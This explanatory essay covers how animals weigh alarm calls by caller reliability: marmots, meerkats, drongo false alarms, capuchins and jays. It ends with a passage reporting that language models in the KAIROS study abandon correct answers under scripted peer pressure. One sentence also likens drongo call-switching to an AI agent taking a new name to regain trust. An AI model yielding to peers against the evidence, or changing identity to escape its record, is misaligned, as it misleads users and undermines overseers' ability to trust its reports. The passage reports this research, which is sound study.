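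The result depends on checks being easy and fairly safe. Blumstein and Daniel put their bait only one or two metres from a burrow, so a marmot could look around with shelter close by. Checking can be risky even near a burrow. Blumstein (2007), in *The Evolution of Alarm Communication in Rodents*, describes watching two golden eagles hunt marmots together in Colorado. The marmots ran to their burrows and reared up to watch one eagle circling above them, while the other flew in low behind cover. No marmot was caught that day, but watching the first eagle had distracted them from the second. Animals with a poor view have more reason to rely on callers. In the model by Turner and colleagues, natural selection most favours responding to another species' alarms when the listener is bad at spotting threats itself.

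Checking may also show the receiver whether the caller was right, a benefit the table leaves out. An animal that ignores a caller may never notice that the caller has become more reliable. Marmots have few chances to learn. Blumstein's team recorded 1,677 bouts of calling in 3,553 hours of observation, or about one every two hours from all the animals they were watching.

A marmot's reliability may also change from day to day. Blumstein and his colleagues compared droppings from 29 females on a day when each called from a trap and a day when she did not. The droppings contained more breakdown products of stress hormones on the days when the females called. If stress makes a marmot call more readily whether or not a predator is near, some callers may be unreliable only for a while. A listener would have to keep checking such callers to notice when they became reliable again and avoid missing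 their true alarms.

The calculation does not explain why marmots went back to eating sooner after an alarm from A, the reliable caller. According to the calculation, a marmot should flee when A calls, which would interrupt its feeding for longer than looking around would. Looking around and finding nothing would not explain the result either. If a marmot that looks around spots 90% of the predators present, the probability of danger after it finds nothing is still about 0.16 if A called, but only 0.006 if B called, so it should stay wary for longer after A's alarm.

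Blumstein's explanation can still work if the reliable caller's predators are much easier to see than the unreliable caller's. The marmots may have learned this in training, because the badger was in plain view whenever the reliable caller called. A marmot that later heard that caller and saw no badger would have good reason to think the caller was mistaken. The other caller's alarms had never come with anything visible, so seeing nothing would be less reassuring. An experimenter could test this by hiding the badger from the listener during training and revealing it only after the reliable caller had called for some time.

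### The lesson for intelligence and defence

Blumstein thinks governments should check warnings from unreliable sources, as marmots do. In *Fourteen Security Lessons from Antipredator Behavior* (Blumstein, 2008), he imagines two callers. Nervous Nelly calls at falling leaves and rustling bushes as well as predators, while Cool-Hand Lucy calls only at predators. Many species ignore Nelly, but a marmot would check for a predator itself. His human example is the FBI agent who warned before the attacks of September 11, 2001 about certain foreigners enrolling in flight schools. The warning gave the authorities little to act on, but Blumstein argues that investigating it might have prevented the attacks.

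That example benefits from hindsight. An intelligence agency receives many vague warnings, and each investigation takes staff away from the others. But higher stakes justify checking less likely dangers. With L = 10, a check is worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeds 2.5%. With L = 100 and the other assumptions unchanged, that minimum drops to about 0.2%, and above about 7% the receiver should act without waiting for a check.

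Blumstein also recalls that Egypt held 40 military exercises on Israel's borders before attacking in 1973, and that Israeli analysts came to discount the troop build-up. After 40 false alarms and no true ones, Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives a warning a score of 1/42, or about 2.4%. A receiver with L = 10 should just about ignore the next warning, but one with L = 100 should investigate. Investigation is also harder for an attacker to exploit, because repeated false alarms don't by themselves make the defender stop looking.

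Ordinary citizens often cannot investigate a warning. Blumstein and Elizabeth Madin examined how the American public responded to the colour-coded terrorism alerts introduced in 2002. Visits to the government's preparedness website and calls to its information line fell over time, and raising the alert level had no detectable effect on either. They see signs of habituation. A higher alert level also did not tell people where to look or what to look for, so they had little to check.

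Blumstein ended his list of lessons by asking for models of when animals should ignore an unreliable caller and when they should investigate. The calculation above is a simple model of this kind, and it predicts that marmots should ignore unreliable callers if the cost of checking is high enough. At L = 10, that happens for caller B once the cost exceeds about 0.46. An experimenter might approximate such a cost by placing the bait where tall grass blocks the view.

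## Meerkats that answer every alarm but weigh the all-clear by its caller

Meerkats are small mongooses that live in groups of three to 50 in the dry parts of southern Africa. They respond in much the same way to an alarm from any group member. Schibler and Manser (2007), in *The irrelevance of individual discrimination in meerkat alarm calls*, found that the calls differ between individuals, but that listeners did not distinguish between callers in playbacks modelled on the vervet experiment.

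Schibler and Manser give two reasons why meerkats answer every alarm. Unreliable callers seem to be rare, so a listener would gain little by keeping track of them, and a meerkat that ignores a real alarm may die.

Meerkats can recognise each other's voices, so an inability to tell callers apart probably doesn't explain why they answer every alarm. Townsend, Allen and Manser (2011), in *A simple test of vocal individual recognition in wild meerkats*, used playbacks to make the same meerkat seem to be in two places at once. Listeners responded more strongly to this than to calls played in a physically possible arrangement, which suggests that they recognised the voice.

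The claim that unreliable callers are rare fits adults better than the young. Hollén, Clutton-Brock and Manser (2008) report in *Ontogenetic changes in alarm-call production and usage in meerkats (Suricata suricatta)* that young meerkats call at harmless things more often than adults do. Their calls are also longer and higher-pitched, so a listener could discount them without remembering any individual. If adults still respond fully to these calls, the danger of ignoring a real alarm must be a more important reason for answering every alarm than the rarity of unreliable callers.

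The sound of the calls may also have affected the test. *Nonlinearities in meerkat alarm calls prevent receivers from habituating* is the title of a 2014 paper by Karp, Manser and colleagues. Nonlinearities are the rough, irregular sounds common in alarm calls and screams. If they keep listeners from getting used to a call, an experiment that relies on habituation could miss listeners' distrust of the caller.

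### What sentinels tell the group

Meerkats dig for insects and small vertebrates with their heads down, so they cannot feed and watch for predators at the same time. Often one of them acts as a sentinel, usually from a raised spot, and gives soft calls throughout, some of which signal that all is well. In *Discrete call types referring to predation risk enhance the efficiency*, Rauber and Manser (2017) played alarms to sentinels, which gave fewer short calls and more of a rarer, longer type for the next 30 seconds. Foragers that heard short calls spent more time feeding than foragers that heard ordinary contact calls, while long calls made foragers look around more. Rauber and Manser therefore describe the short calls as calming and the long ones as warning.

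Rauber and Manser then tested whether it matters who gives the all-clear. In *Experience of the signaller explains the use of social versus personal information* (2018), they played calming calls from 66 sentinels to 112 foragers in nine groups, 544 playbacks in all. Each playback lasted five minutes and came from a loudspeaker one metre up, at a time when no real sentinel was on guard. Individual meerkats' shares of their group's guard duty ranged from 1% to 53%. Rauber and Manser sorted the sentinels into three classes by how often they had stood guard over the previous three months. Rare guards did less than the group average, common guards did more, and a "super guard" stood guard over 50% more often than the next most frequent sentinel in its group.

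Foragers spent 2.1% of the time on watch when they heard a super guard, 3.2% when they heard a common guard and 5.1% when they heard a rare one. Over five minutes, that is about 6, 10 and 15 seconds. Foragers were clearly more watchful with rare guards than with either other class, but the difference between super and common guards could be due to chance (p = 0.070). Foragers were also less watchful when the sentinel was a littermate. The sentinel's age, sex and dominance had no detectable effect.

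The dominance result helps interpret an earlier experiment on dwarf mongooses, which also post sentinels. Kern, Sumner and Radford (2016), in *Sentinel dominance status influences forager use of social information*, played the sentinel calls of one dominant and one subordinate male to a female in each of eight groups. The females spent less time on watch when they heard the dominant male. But dominant mongooses also guard more often and from higher posts, so the females may have been responding to the male's experience or to the good view they expected him to have. Rauber and Manser could separate experience from rank because how often a meerkat guards does not correlate with its age or dominance.

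Nobody measured whether the super guards were more reliable. Rauber and Manser used how often a meerkat guarded as a proxy for its experience, and suggest that experienced sentinels judge danger better. Foragers may instead relax because they hear a familiar voice. They hear super guards most often, and if littermates spend more time together, familiarity would explain the littermate effect too. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making a frequent sentinel give the all-clear while a model predator is in view. If foragers track reliability, they should be more watchful the next time they hear that sentinel.

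### Why a false all-clear differs from a false alarm

Rauber and Manser argue that meerkats can be choosier about all-clears because misjudging one is less serious than ignoring an alarm. A meerkat that distrusts an all-clear looks around more and loses a few seconds of feeding time, whereas one that distrusts an alarm keeps feeding when it may be in danger. Believing a false all-clear is still dangerous, because the forager has its head in a hole while a predator approaches.

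Feeding time alone would not explain why meerkats treat the two calls differently. They hear an alarm about every 45 minutes and relax within about a minute, so ignoring every alarm would save roughly four minutes in a three-hour foraging session. A group has a sentinel on guard for about 71 of those 180 minutes, and spending 2.1% rather than 5.1% of that time on watch would save a meerkat about two minutes. The two savings are similar, but ignoring alarms is much riskier.

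A caller's identity can matter for one type of call but not the other because a listener's response depends on whether the probability of danger crosses a threshold. Suppose two sentinels each raise a false alarm on 5% of safe occasions, but one spots 95% of predators and the other 40%. Each gives the all-clear whenever it doesn't raise an alarm, and danger is present on 2% of occasions. If being caught is 100 times as bad as fleeing, by the marmot calculation a listener should look around once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.2% and flee immediately once it exceeds about 7%.

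| Sentinel | Danger after its alarm | Danger after its all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Spots 95% of predators | 28%: flee | 0.1%: keep digging |
| Spots 40% of predators | 14%: flee | 1.3%: look around |

Both alarms call for the same response, but the all-clears call for different ones, because the reliability of an all-clear, like that of a caller's silence, depends mostly on how many predators the sentinel misses.

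However, a forager would struggle to learn how often each sentinel misses a predator. The sharp-eyed sentinel would give one false all-clear in a thousand occasions and the other sentinel would give 12, and the forager might survive few of these errors or never notice them. It can learn much sooner which group members stand guard most often. If frequent guards do tend to be better at spotting predators, the forager could rely on how often a sentinel stands guard instead of a record of its mistakes.

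Dwarf mongooses do not respond to every alarm in the same way either. In *Contextual variation in the alarm call responses of dwarf mongooses, Helogale parvula*, Kern, Laker and Radford (2017) played the same alarm to each of 18 dwarf mongooses from ground level and from a height of 1.5 metres. The mongooses were more likely to respond to the raised call, probably because a sentinel has a better view than a forager. They were also more likely to respond after eating a quarter of a boiled egg, when lost feeding time mattered less. When they did respond, they were more likely to run if the call came from ground level, perhaps because a forager usually spots a predator only when it is close. A listener can thus judge an alarm by where it comes from, without keeping a record of the caller.

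### When telling callers apart pays

An animal has obvious reasons to recognise its own chick or a rival's territorial mark, but its reasons to care who gives an alarm are less clear. Pollard tested the idea that a listener can respond to predators more efficiently if it knows how reliable each caller is. Her model compares how listeners fare with five ways of responding, one of which is to treat callers differently. She varied the listeners' surroundings, life history and social conditions, including how much predation they faced and how accurate callers were.

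Listeners that told callers apart did best under the widest range of conditions. Their advantage was substantial except when predation was very low and callers were highly accurate, because listeners then had few predators to avoid and few mistakes to discount.

Meerkats only partly fit this exception. Their callers may be accurate, as Schibler and Manser suppose, but a group that hears an alarm every 45 minutes probably does not live somewhere very safe. Pollard's result is also hard to reconcile with the simple threshold calculation, in which the caller's identity stops mattering when being caught is harmful enough. But interruptions to feeding add up, so a listener that can safely ignore some alarms may gain more than the calculation accounts for.

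Pollard also suggests that the benefit to listeners could lead callers to evolve more distinctive voices. Ground squirrels and marmots often live among close relatives, so a caller that is easy to recognise helps its kin to judge its alarms. Voices would have to be more distinctive in larger groups. Consistent with this, Pollard and Blumstein (2012), in *Evolving communicative complexity*, report that across eight species of ground squirrels, prairie dogs and marmots, group size accounted for more than 88% of the variation in how much information about identity alarm calls carried. Three other measures of social complexity did not predict it.

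Eight species are a small sample, and distinctive alarm calls do not prove that listeners use them to judge reliability. Meerkats have individually distinct alarm calls, but listeners respond the same way whichever meerkat is calling. Voices may differ because bodies differ, or because recognizing individuals is useful for other calls.

### Accurate callers that warn of the wrong predators

Meerkats in a group face much the same predators, so a caller that is right about its own danger is usually right about the listener's. Callers of other species often face different dangers from the listener. Turner and colleagues therefore distinguish a call's reliability from its relevance, the degree to which it refers to predators that threaten the caller and the listener equally. Hornbills in West Africa respond to Diana monkeys' eagle alarms but not to their leopard alarms, because eagles hunt hornbills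 and leopards rarely do. The leopard alarms may be accurate, but they are irrelevant to hornbills. Dwarf mongooses likewise respond to the alarms of tree squirrels, which share their predators, but ignore those of baboons, which do not.

Meerkats distinguish between callers of other species, though they treat all callers in their own group alike. Falk, Watson and colleagues (2026) found that wild meerkats were more likely to respond to alarms from species that live around them than from species that live elsewhere (*Exploring mechanisms underlying heterospecific alarm call responses in meerkats and yellow mongooses*). Captive meerkats, which had never met any of these species, made no such distinction. Wild meerkats therefore seem to learn which species' alarms are worth answering.

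The relevance of a call can also depend on where the listener lives. In *Predator experience enhances giraffe vigilance to oxpecker alarm calls*, researchers played the alarms of oxpeckers, birds that perch on large mammals, to 53 giraffes in three areas, only one of which had lions. Giraffes with experience of predators were more vigilant in response to the calls.

In Turner and colleagues' model, relevance can matter more than reliability. The caller's best threshold for giving the alarm is

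d/2 + (1/d) × ln((1 − p)/p) − (1/d) × ln v

Here p is the probability that a predator is present, and d measures how well the caller tells predators from harmless things. The caller's vulnerability, v, is what the caller gains by escaping a real predator divided by what it loses by fleeing unnecessarily. The first two terms give the threshold with the fewest total errors, and the last term lowers it for a vulnerable caller. If caller and listener face the same predators, the listener does best with a caller whose v matches its own.

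Suppose p = 0.2, d = 2, and the listener's v = 3. The table compares two callers over a thousand occasions, counting each unnecessary flight as a loss of 1 and each missed predator as a loss of 3.

| Caller | Predators missed | False alarms | All errors | Listener's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the fewest errors | 76 | 36 | 112 | 264 |
| As vulnerable as the listener | 39 | 101 | 140 | 218 |

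The second caller is wrong more often, but the listener is better off with it because it makes fewer of the most harmful errors. A less vulnerable listener, with v = 0.5, is better off with the first caller, losing 74 rather than about 121, so no single reliability figure can rank these callers for every listener.

*Multiple adaptive and non-adaptive processes determine responsiveness to heterospecific alarm calls* reports 2,433 playbacks from a study of 12 species in the savannah of Kenya's Masai Mara, where many herbivores graze together. To measure a caller's consistency from a listener's point of view, the researchers multiplied the probability that the caller calls at a given predator by the listener's vulnerability to that predator and by how common the predator is, then added up the results for all predators. Calling at every jackal therefore adds little to a gazelle's score for a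 buffalo listener, because buffalo have little to fear from jackals.

Animals responded most to callers their own size or slightly larger, which tend to have the same predators. They also raised their heads more often for consistent callers, but this effect appeared in only one of six measures of response. The researchers detected no difference in response to callers that also gave alarms about predators irrelevant to the listener. The threshold calculation predicts this if missing a predator is much worse than fleeing unnecessarily. But the animals also responded more to calls that sounded like their own and to calls from common species, so they were not judging callers by usefulness alone.

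Another savannah study suggests that false alarms do matter. Meredith Palmer and Abby Gross played the alarm calls of impalas, zebras and wildebeest, which often graze together. Impalas responded to all three species, but more to zebras and wildebeest than to other impalas, according to Africa Geographic. Palmer attributes this to differences in reliability: an impala might have a 25% chance of calling at waving grass, while zebras are more discriminating. According to the headline of Popular Science's *Impalas are the wimps of the animal kingdom*, other species know that impalas are wimps.

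The two studies may be measuring different mistakes. The Masai Mara researchers calculated a call's reliability from responses to photographs of five predators, so an alarm at a jackal could lower a caller's reliability but an alarm at waving grass could not. With Palmer's 25%, an impala's alarm also still has a 75% chance of being real, far above the 7% at which the listener in the earlier example should flee. Such a small difference in reliability should rarely decide whether an animal responds, though it could affect how long the animal stays on watch before grazing again.

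## Drongos, capuchins and jays: callers that profit from false alarms

An impala that gives an alarm call at waving grass gains nothing when its neighbours run. Other callers profit from false alarms, usually because the listener abandons food that the caller can take. A careless caller errs more or less at random, but these callers give false alarms when the listener has food to lose, so their average false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how far a listener with food should trust them.

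Biologists call such alarms functionally deceptive. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for functional deception: the call belongs to the caller's normal repertoire, the caller gives it outside its usual context so that listeners are likely to misread it, and the listeners' usual response benefits the caller. The caller need not intend to mislead anyone. A monkey that once called near food, saw others run and got a meal could learn to repeat the call.

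### Drongos that change their call

The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of southern Africa, spends over a quarter of its time following other animals, including meerkats and group-living birds called pied babblers. When a drongo sees a predator, it gives a true alarm and the animals around it flee. It sometimes also gives a false alarm when one of them finds a large piece of food, then swoops down to take what the animal drops. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts by 64 drongos during 847.5 hours of observation in the Kalahari Desert. Stolen food made up 23% of what the drongos ate. According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, about half of the thefts involved a false alarm, and the rest involved other means, such as force.

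Tom Flower also compared false alarms with attacks, in a study described by the University of Cape Town. False alarms succeeded no more often than attacks did. But a drongo whose false alarm failed could still attack, and these attacks worked as well as any others, so thefts that began with a false alarm succeeded more often overall. If each method worked 40% of the time, for example, a drongo that always attacked after a failed alarm would succeed 64% of the time. The real gain was probably smaller, because drongos rarely did this. They used false alarms most against species larger than themselves, which are better at defending their food.

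Each drongo in the Kalahari study had between nine and 32 types of alarm call. The birds used 51 types in false alarms, of which six were their own and 45 were imitations of other species' alarms. To test the effect of imitation, Flower and colleagues gave food to 20 babblers and played them four types of drongo call: a territorial call, the drongo's own alarm, an imitation of a starling's alarm and an imitation of a babbler's alarm. The babblers took longer to start eating again after either imitation than after the drongo's own alarm. They responded about equally to the two imitations, yet wild drongos favour the alarm of the species they are robbing. Flower and colleagues suggest that matching the alarm to the victim is a useful rule of thumb for a bird that robs many species.

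A second experiment tested how babblers respond when a drongo repeats a false alarm. Each of 22 babblers heard three false alarms, 20 minutes apart. If all three were of the same type, the babblers responded more briefly to the third than to the first. If the third was of a new type, their response did not get shorter. This was true whether the change was from the drongo's own alarm to the starling imitation or the other way round.

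Wild drongos take advantage of this. When they repeatedly tried to rob the same target, they changed their call in 74% of 151 attempts, and they were more likely to change it after a failure. After a failure, an attempt with a changed call was more than four times as likely to succeed, according to Science News' *Bird mimicry lets hustlers keep cheating*. That comparison is based on only 60 attempts (p = 0.045), and the drongos chose when to change, so something else about those attempts may have helped. The playbacks are better evidence because the experimenters chose the calls.

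Drongos could do all this without any idea of what their victims believe. In *The Bird That Cries Wolf Changes Its Lies* (Yong, 2014), the animal-intelligence researcher Nathan Emery points to a simple rule, "win-stay, lose-shift", in which an animal repeats a call that worked and replaces one that failed. Flower also doubts that drongos intend to manipulate minds. The rule fits their behavior only roughly, though. If the 60 attempts were the only ones that followed a failure, drongos must also have changed their call after more than half of their successes.

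### Why a record for each type of call fails

Suppose a babbler keeps a separate trust score for each type of call. With an action threshold of 0.1, it ignores a new type after eight false alarms. A drongo with 17 types, the average in the Kalahari, can therefore give 136 false alarms before the babbler ignores them all. If the babbler kept one record for the drongo, it would stop responding after eight. Real babblers lose interest much faster, but a drongo can still regain their trust by switching to a new type of call, as an AI agent can by taking a new name.

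Imitation makes the problem worse because the drongo also benefits from the true alarms of the species it copies. If a babbler has heard 40 true alarms from starlings, the drongo can give 368 false ones before the score for starling alarms falls to 0.1. By then the babbler would also be ignoring alarms from real starlings.

Listeners could solve both problems by keeping a single record of the drongo's reliability across all its calls. Flower and colleagues make the same point, citing the vervets that distrusted a monkey's chutters after her false wrrs. They add that natural selection may then favour deceivers that disguise their identity. Drongos may already do this. If babblers had recognised the drongo behind each imitation, they would have had little reason to respond more to the imitations than to the drongo's own alarm. But babblers might eventually get used to the drongo's whole repertoire,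 which an experiment with three calls could not show.

Babblers that ignored drongos altogether would also lose a good guard. With a drongo on watch, babblers spend less time looking around and find more food. The arrangement may even be closer to mutual benefit than to parasitism, according to All About Birds' *Thieves With Benefits*, although drongos rob the clumsier young babblers more often than adults. The drongo's true alarms keep its false ones believable, even if it is not deliberately building a good record to exploit.

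### Capuchins and the banana platforms

A listener that can't tell who is calling can still learn when false alarms are likely. Tufted capuchin monkeys in the forests of Iguazú, Argentina, seem to do this. They give calls known as hiccups when they see wild cats or snakes, and also when they are competing for food.

For *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) hung wooden platforms from branches, put pieces of banana on them and followed one or two monkeys at a time until the food was gone. He counted a burst of hiccups as deceptive only if he saw no possible threat, the caller showed no other sign of fear, and the call did not follow another alarm or an attack by another monkey. Such calls occurred in 25 of 499 observations, and in 24 of those the caller was a low-ranking monkey, which could not push others off the food. The monkeys also gave more false alarms when the bananas were on only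 a few platforms, where dominant monkeys could keep them to themselves.

Ten of the 25 false alarms made at least one other monkey flee, and in seven of those cases the caller probably got more to eat. Four times it entered a platform that others had just left, and three times it kept eating on a platform while others jumped off. In the remaining three cases, some monkeys stayed on the platform, so the caller could not enter.

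Wheeler could not tell whether the callers meant to deceive. They may have learned that calling leads to food. They may also have been stressed, since captive capuchins with high levels of a stress hormone give more of these calls. Low-ranking monkeys shut out from a pile of bananas have reason to be stressed. If stress caused their calls, the calls would have helped them get food without being a deliberate tactic.

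Wheeler (2010), in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, compared listeners' responses to hiccup calls at the platforms with their responses elsewhere, leaving out calls with a visible cause.

| Where the monkey heard the call | Fled | Only looked around | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from contested food (44 calls) | 27.3% | 25.0% | 47.7% |
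| At the banana platforms (105 calls) | 7.6% | 21.9% | 70.5% |

The monkeys fled much less often at the platforms but looked around about as often as elsewhere. This response makes sense when an alarm may be a trick, because a monkey that only looks around keeps its place at the food.

### Sound or context

The monkeys might have heard a difference between true and false alarms, or they might have become more sceptical of any alarm near food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, tested both ideas. They took 28 measurements of hiccups from 163 bouts of calling. A statistical classifier then sorted the hiccups into calls given at predators, calls given after an attack by another monkey and calls given near food for no visible reason. It sorted 44% correctly, compared with 33% expected by chance, but did no better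 than chance once they allowed for differences between individual voices.

They also ran playbacks, all away from contested food, because a classifier might miss a difference that monkeys can hear. Twelve monkeys heard hiccups that others had given at predators (nearly always models or recordings of predators), and ten fled or looked around. Twelve other monkeys heard false alarms recorded during competition, and 11 fled or looked around. Seven of these fled, compared with two of those that heard the hiccups given at predators. The difference in fleeing could be due to chance (p = 0.089), and it is the opposite of what we would expect if the false alarms sounded false to the monkeys.

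Context therefore explains the capuchins' behaviour better than sound does, but the size of its effect is less certain. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt contrast the few monkeys that ignored the playbacks with the 70.5% that ignored hiccups at the platforms. But monkeys also ignored nearly half of the natural calls they heard away from food, perhaps because many callers were further away than the loudspeaker, which was usually at 10 to 15 metres. The two rows of the table are a fairer comparison.

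An apparent false alarm may be a different kind of call, so it matters whether it sounds like a real alarm. *Assessing false alarm calls by a drongo* reports that greater racket-tailed drongos caught more food after their supposed false alarms, but that these calls resembled the ones they make when chasing each other more than the ones they make at predators. Other birds may therefore have been responding to a threat from the drongo.

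The playbacks also make it unlikely that capuchins ignore callers with a bad record. Ten of the 12 false alarms played came from low-ranking monkeys, which are the most prone to false alarms, and listeners still reacted. Low-ranking monkeys are often among the first to spot a decoy predator, so ignoring them everywhere could be dangerous. Although nobody has tested this, listeners may discount them only near food, much as vervets discount a caller only on one subject.

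It is also unclear whether the capuchins distrust alarms near food. They may believe an alarm and still ignore it because fleeing would mean losing the food. Suppose a predator is present on 2% of occasions, callers report 90% of predators, and they raise false alarms on 5% of safe occasions. An alarm then means a 27% chance of danger. If a monkey loses 1 unit by fleeing and 10 by being caught, it should flee whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. Near food, false alarms might rise to 30% of safe occasions, which lowers the chance of danger to 6%, so the monkey should stay. But it should also stay if alarms are as reliable as before and fleeing means losing bananas worth another 3 units, because the threshold for fleeing rises to 40%, above the 27% chance of danger.

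Wheeler and Hammerschmidt propose using barks to tell these explanations apart. Capuchins bark at birds of prey and do not seem to use this call deceptively. If monkeys at a platform also ignored barks, fear of losing food would be the better explanation. If they fled from barks but not from hiccups, they would be discounting the call that others misuse.

Golden snub-nosed monkeys in China show no such caution. Wang and colleagues filmed them at a feeding site and classed 3,915 of 7,772 alarm calls as deceptive, and only 221 followed a possible threat. The monkeys responded more in winter and in bad weather, when competition for food was probably strongest. They did not respond less to females, even though females gave the most false alarms. However, the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress, in which case many of these alarms were not false.

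### Jays that trust their old companions

Siberian jays live in groups of a breeding pair and up to five other birds, which share a territory and depend on the food they store there for the winter. Intruding neighbours sometimes give the call for a perched hawk when there is no hawk, which gets them access to food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, tested whether breeders judge this call by who gives it. They put out pig fat, waited until a breeder was feeding alone and played the call from a loudspeaker three or four metres away.

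In the first experiment, 12 breeders heard a bird that had lived in their group two to five years earlier and, on another day, a stranger from at least six kilometres away. In the second, 28 breeders heard a current neighbour and a stranger. The table also gives the times for jays that heard no call.

| Caller | Average time until the jay left | Average time until it returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 s | 68.0 s |
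| Former group member | 0.3 s | 437.2 s |
| Stranger, first experiment | 9.2 s | 183.6 s |
| Neighbour | 20.1 s | 193.0 s |
| Stranger, second experiment | 15.2 s | 131.7 s |

The jays fled at once only when the caller was a former group member. They responded about equally weakly to strangers and to neighbours, which they meet about once a day. Familiarity was therefore not enough to earn their trust, and they distrusted even callers that had never deceived them. Kinship and time spent living together made no detectable difference, though 12 birds are too few to rule out a modest one.

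Cunha and Griesser conclude that jays use their social relationship with a caller to judge its reliability. A jay could then judge callers by group membership instead of their past alarms, and would not have to lose meals to find out which outsiders give false alarms. But the jays had also heard their former companions' alarms for as long as they lived together. A bird that starts with little trust in every stranger and gains trust after true alarms would respond in the same way. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by repeatedly playing a current group member's hawk call with no hawk present. If membership alone counts, the listener should go on trusting that bird for longer than the bird's record would justify.

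It is also unclear how a jay recognises an old companion. It may remember the companion's voice, or it may trust any call that sounds like its own group's. The second is possible because former group members' calls are more alike than those of neighbours or strangers, and an outsider could exploit it by learning to sound like the group. Cunha and Griesser doubt that groups have a common sound, because almost all breeding partners grew up on different territories.

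Ignoring outsiders endangers a jay when their call is true. The researchers observed a false hawk call about every fifth day but a perched hawk only about once every 8.5 months, or roughly 50 false calls for each hawk. Even if outsiders called at every hawk, only about 2% of their calls would be true. Ignoring them makes sense only if staying put with a hawk nearby does a jay, on average, less than about 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary flight. That is far from certain, because hawks are these jays' main cause of death.

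The jays reduce this risk by not ignoring outsiders completely. They left sooner after an outsider's call than when they heard nothing, although Cunha and Griesser measured the visits without calls in a later year. If a hawk had really been nearby, the birds would still have spent some nine to 20 seconds longer in the open than after a companion's warning. In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding with juveniles left immediately when they heard a stranger's hawk call. Cunha and Griesser think the breeders do so because juveniles learn from them how to respond. The breeders' response also gives neighbours a reason to keep making false calls.

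Jays can judge alarm callers by group membership because companions share a territory and its food stores, so they have little to gain by misleading one another. The same rule would work poorly for capuchins, whose false alarms come from members of their own group.

### What keeps false alarms in check

The more often a call is false, the less a listener should respond to it. But when missing a predator would be disastrous, a listener should flee even from calls that are usually false, so deceivers can give more false alarms without being ignored. Wheeler therefore expects capuchins to flee even from calls that may be false, since being tricked loses them only a little food and a predator could kill them.

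Some evidence suggests that overuse makes false alarms less effective. Golden snub-nosed monkeys were more likely to flee when more time had passed since the last false alarm. Drongos do not use false alarms in every theft, even though the alarms raise their overall success, and the University of Cape Town account suggests that they may be saving them for when they are most useful. Overuse deters a caller more when listeners distrust that individual, who then bears the whole loss of credibility, than when they distrust the type of call and the loss is shared by everyone who uses it.

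Callers also have no need to deceive animals they can push aside. Wheeler describes an experiment in which great tits gave false alarms when feeding near others of similar or higher rank, but not when all their companions were subordinates.

Kinship should discourage deception too, because a caller that takes food from relatives harms animals that share its genes. But it does not always prevent deception. Wang and colleagues note that Arctic foxes give false warnings to drive cubs away from food. The jays seemed to trust unrelated companions as much as relatives, so a shared interest in the territory may matter more than kinship.

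The evidence for punishment is weaker. Cunha and Griesser cite Marc Hauser's 1992 report that rhesus monkeys punish cheaters, but those cheaters had kept quiet about food, as Wheeler points out, and had not raised false alarms. None of the drongo, capuchin or jay studies describes a victim attacking a caller for a false alarm. To punish a caller, the victim would have to realise that there was no predator and identify who had called, which is difficult when a drongo imitates a starling.

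## Whether language models discount a peer that has been wrong

Researchers can run something like a playback experiment on a language model by showing it a written record of how its peers answered earlier questions. A peer is another agent that answers the same questions, and in most of these experiments the researchers script its answers. The model then sees the peers' answers to a new question before giving its own.

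A model can fail a test of whether it discounts an unreliable peer by ignoring the peer's record, or by reading the record correctly and still deferring to a majority or a confident argument. It can also overreact and stop trusting a good source after a single mistake.

### Peers that used to agree with the model

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built a quiz called KAIROS for *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*. They first gave a model about 3,000 multiple-choice questions to answer alone. They then wrote a four-round history in which three to six peers had agreed with the model in anywhere from none to all of the rounds. Finally, they asked each question again and showed the model new peer answers that either matched or contradicted its first answer. They tested five small 2024 models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

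The models kept roughly 64% to 74% of the answers they had got right when answering alone. The table shows this rate for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Peers' new answer | Peers had never agreed with the model | Peers had always agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| The most plausible wrong answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| The least plausible wrong answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |

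Qwen only slightly discounted peers that had never agreed with it. It still changed almost a third of its correct answers when such peers supported a plausible wrong answer.

Peers can also correct a model's mistakes, so yielding is not always harmful. If a model alone is right on a share c of questions, keeps a share R of those answers and corrects a share U of its mistakes, its accuracy changes by

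(1 − c) × U − c × (1 − R)

On its own, Qwen2.5-14B answered about 64% of the questions correctly. If it keeps 74% of those correct answers when it works with peers, it loses about 17 percentage points of accuracy and must correct 46% of its mistakes to make up for that loss. On average, the five models were 7.7% less accurate with peers than without.

Prompts did little to help. Without a special prompt, the models averaged 52.4% with peers present. Encouraging them to trust their own judgement left that figure unchanged, and asking them to reflect on their answer lowered it to 48.2%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised it to 60.7% in the best version. But those models scored 65.6% alone, so the presence of peers still lowered their scores by about as much as before.

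Fine-tuning on correct answers doubled the relative loss to 15.8%. The models may have learned to copy their peers. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B kept every correct answer that its peers repeated, and Llama 3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its mistakes when the peers gave the right answer, up from 44.1%. When the peers gave a plausible wrong answer, fine-tuned models could do worse than models that had not been fine-tuned.

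Unlike the vervet experiment, the published procedure gives all the peers in a quiz the same history, so the model never has to choose between a peer with a good record and one with a bad record. Cheney and Seyfarth needed a second monkey's chutter to show that listeners distrusted one caller and not every caller.

The peers' track records also show how often they agreed with the model, not how often they were right. A peer that always agreed with Qwen2.5-14B would have been right about 64% of the time, and one that always disagreed could have been right up to 36% of the time. A vervet also judges callers by its own observations, but it can check a call by looking for the rival group, while the model can only compare a peer's answer with its own earlier guess.

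### Peers that used to be right

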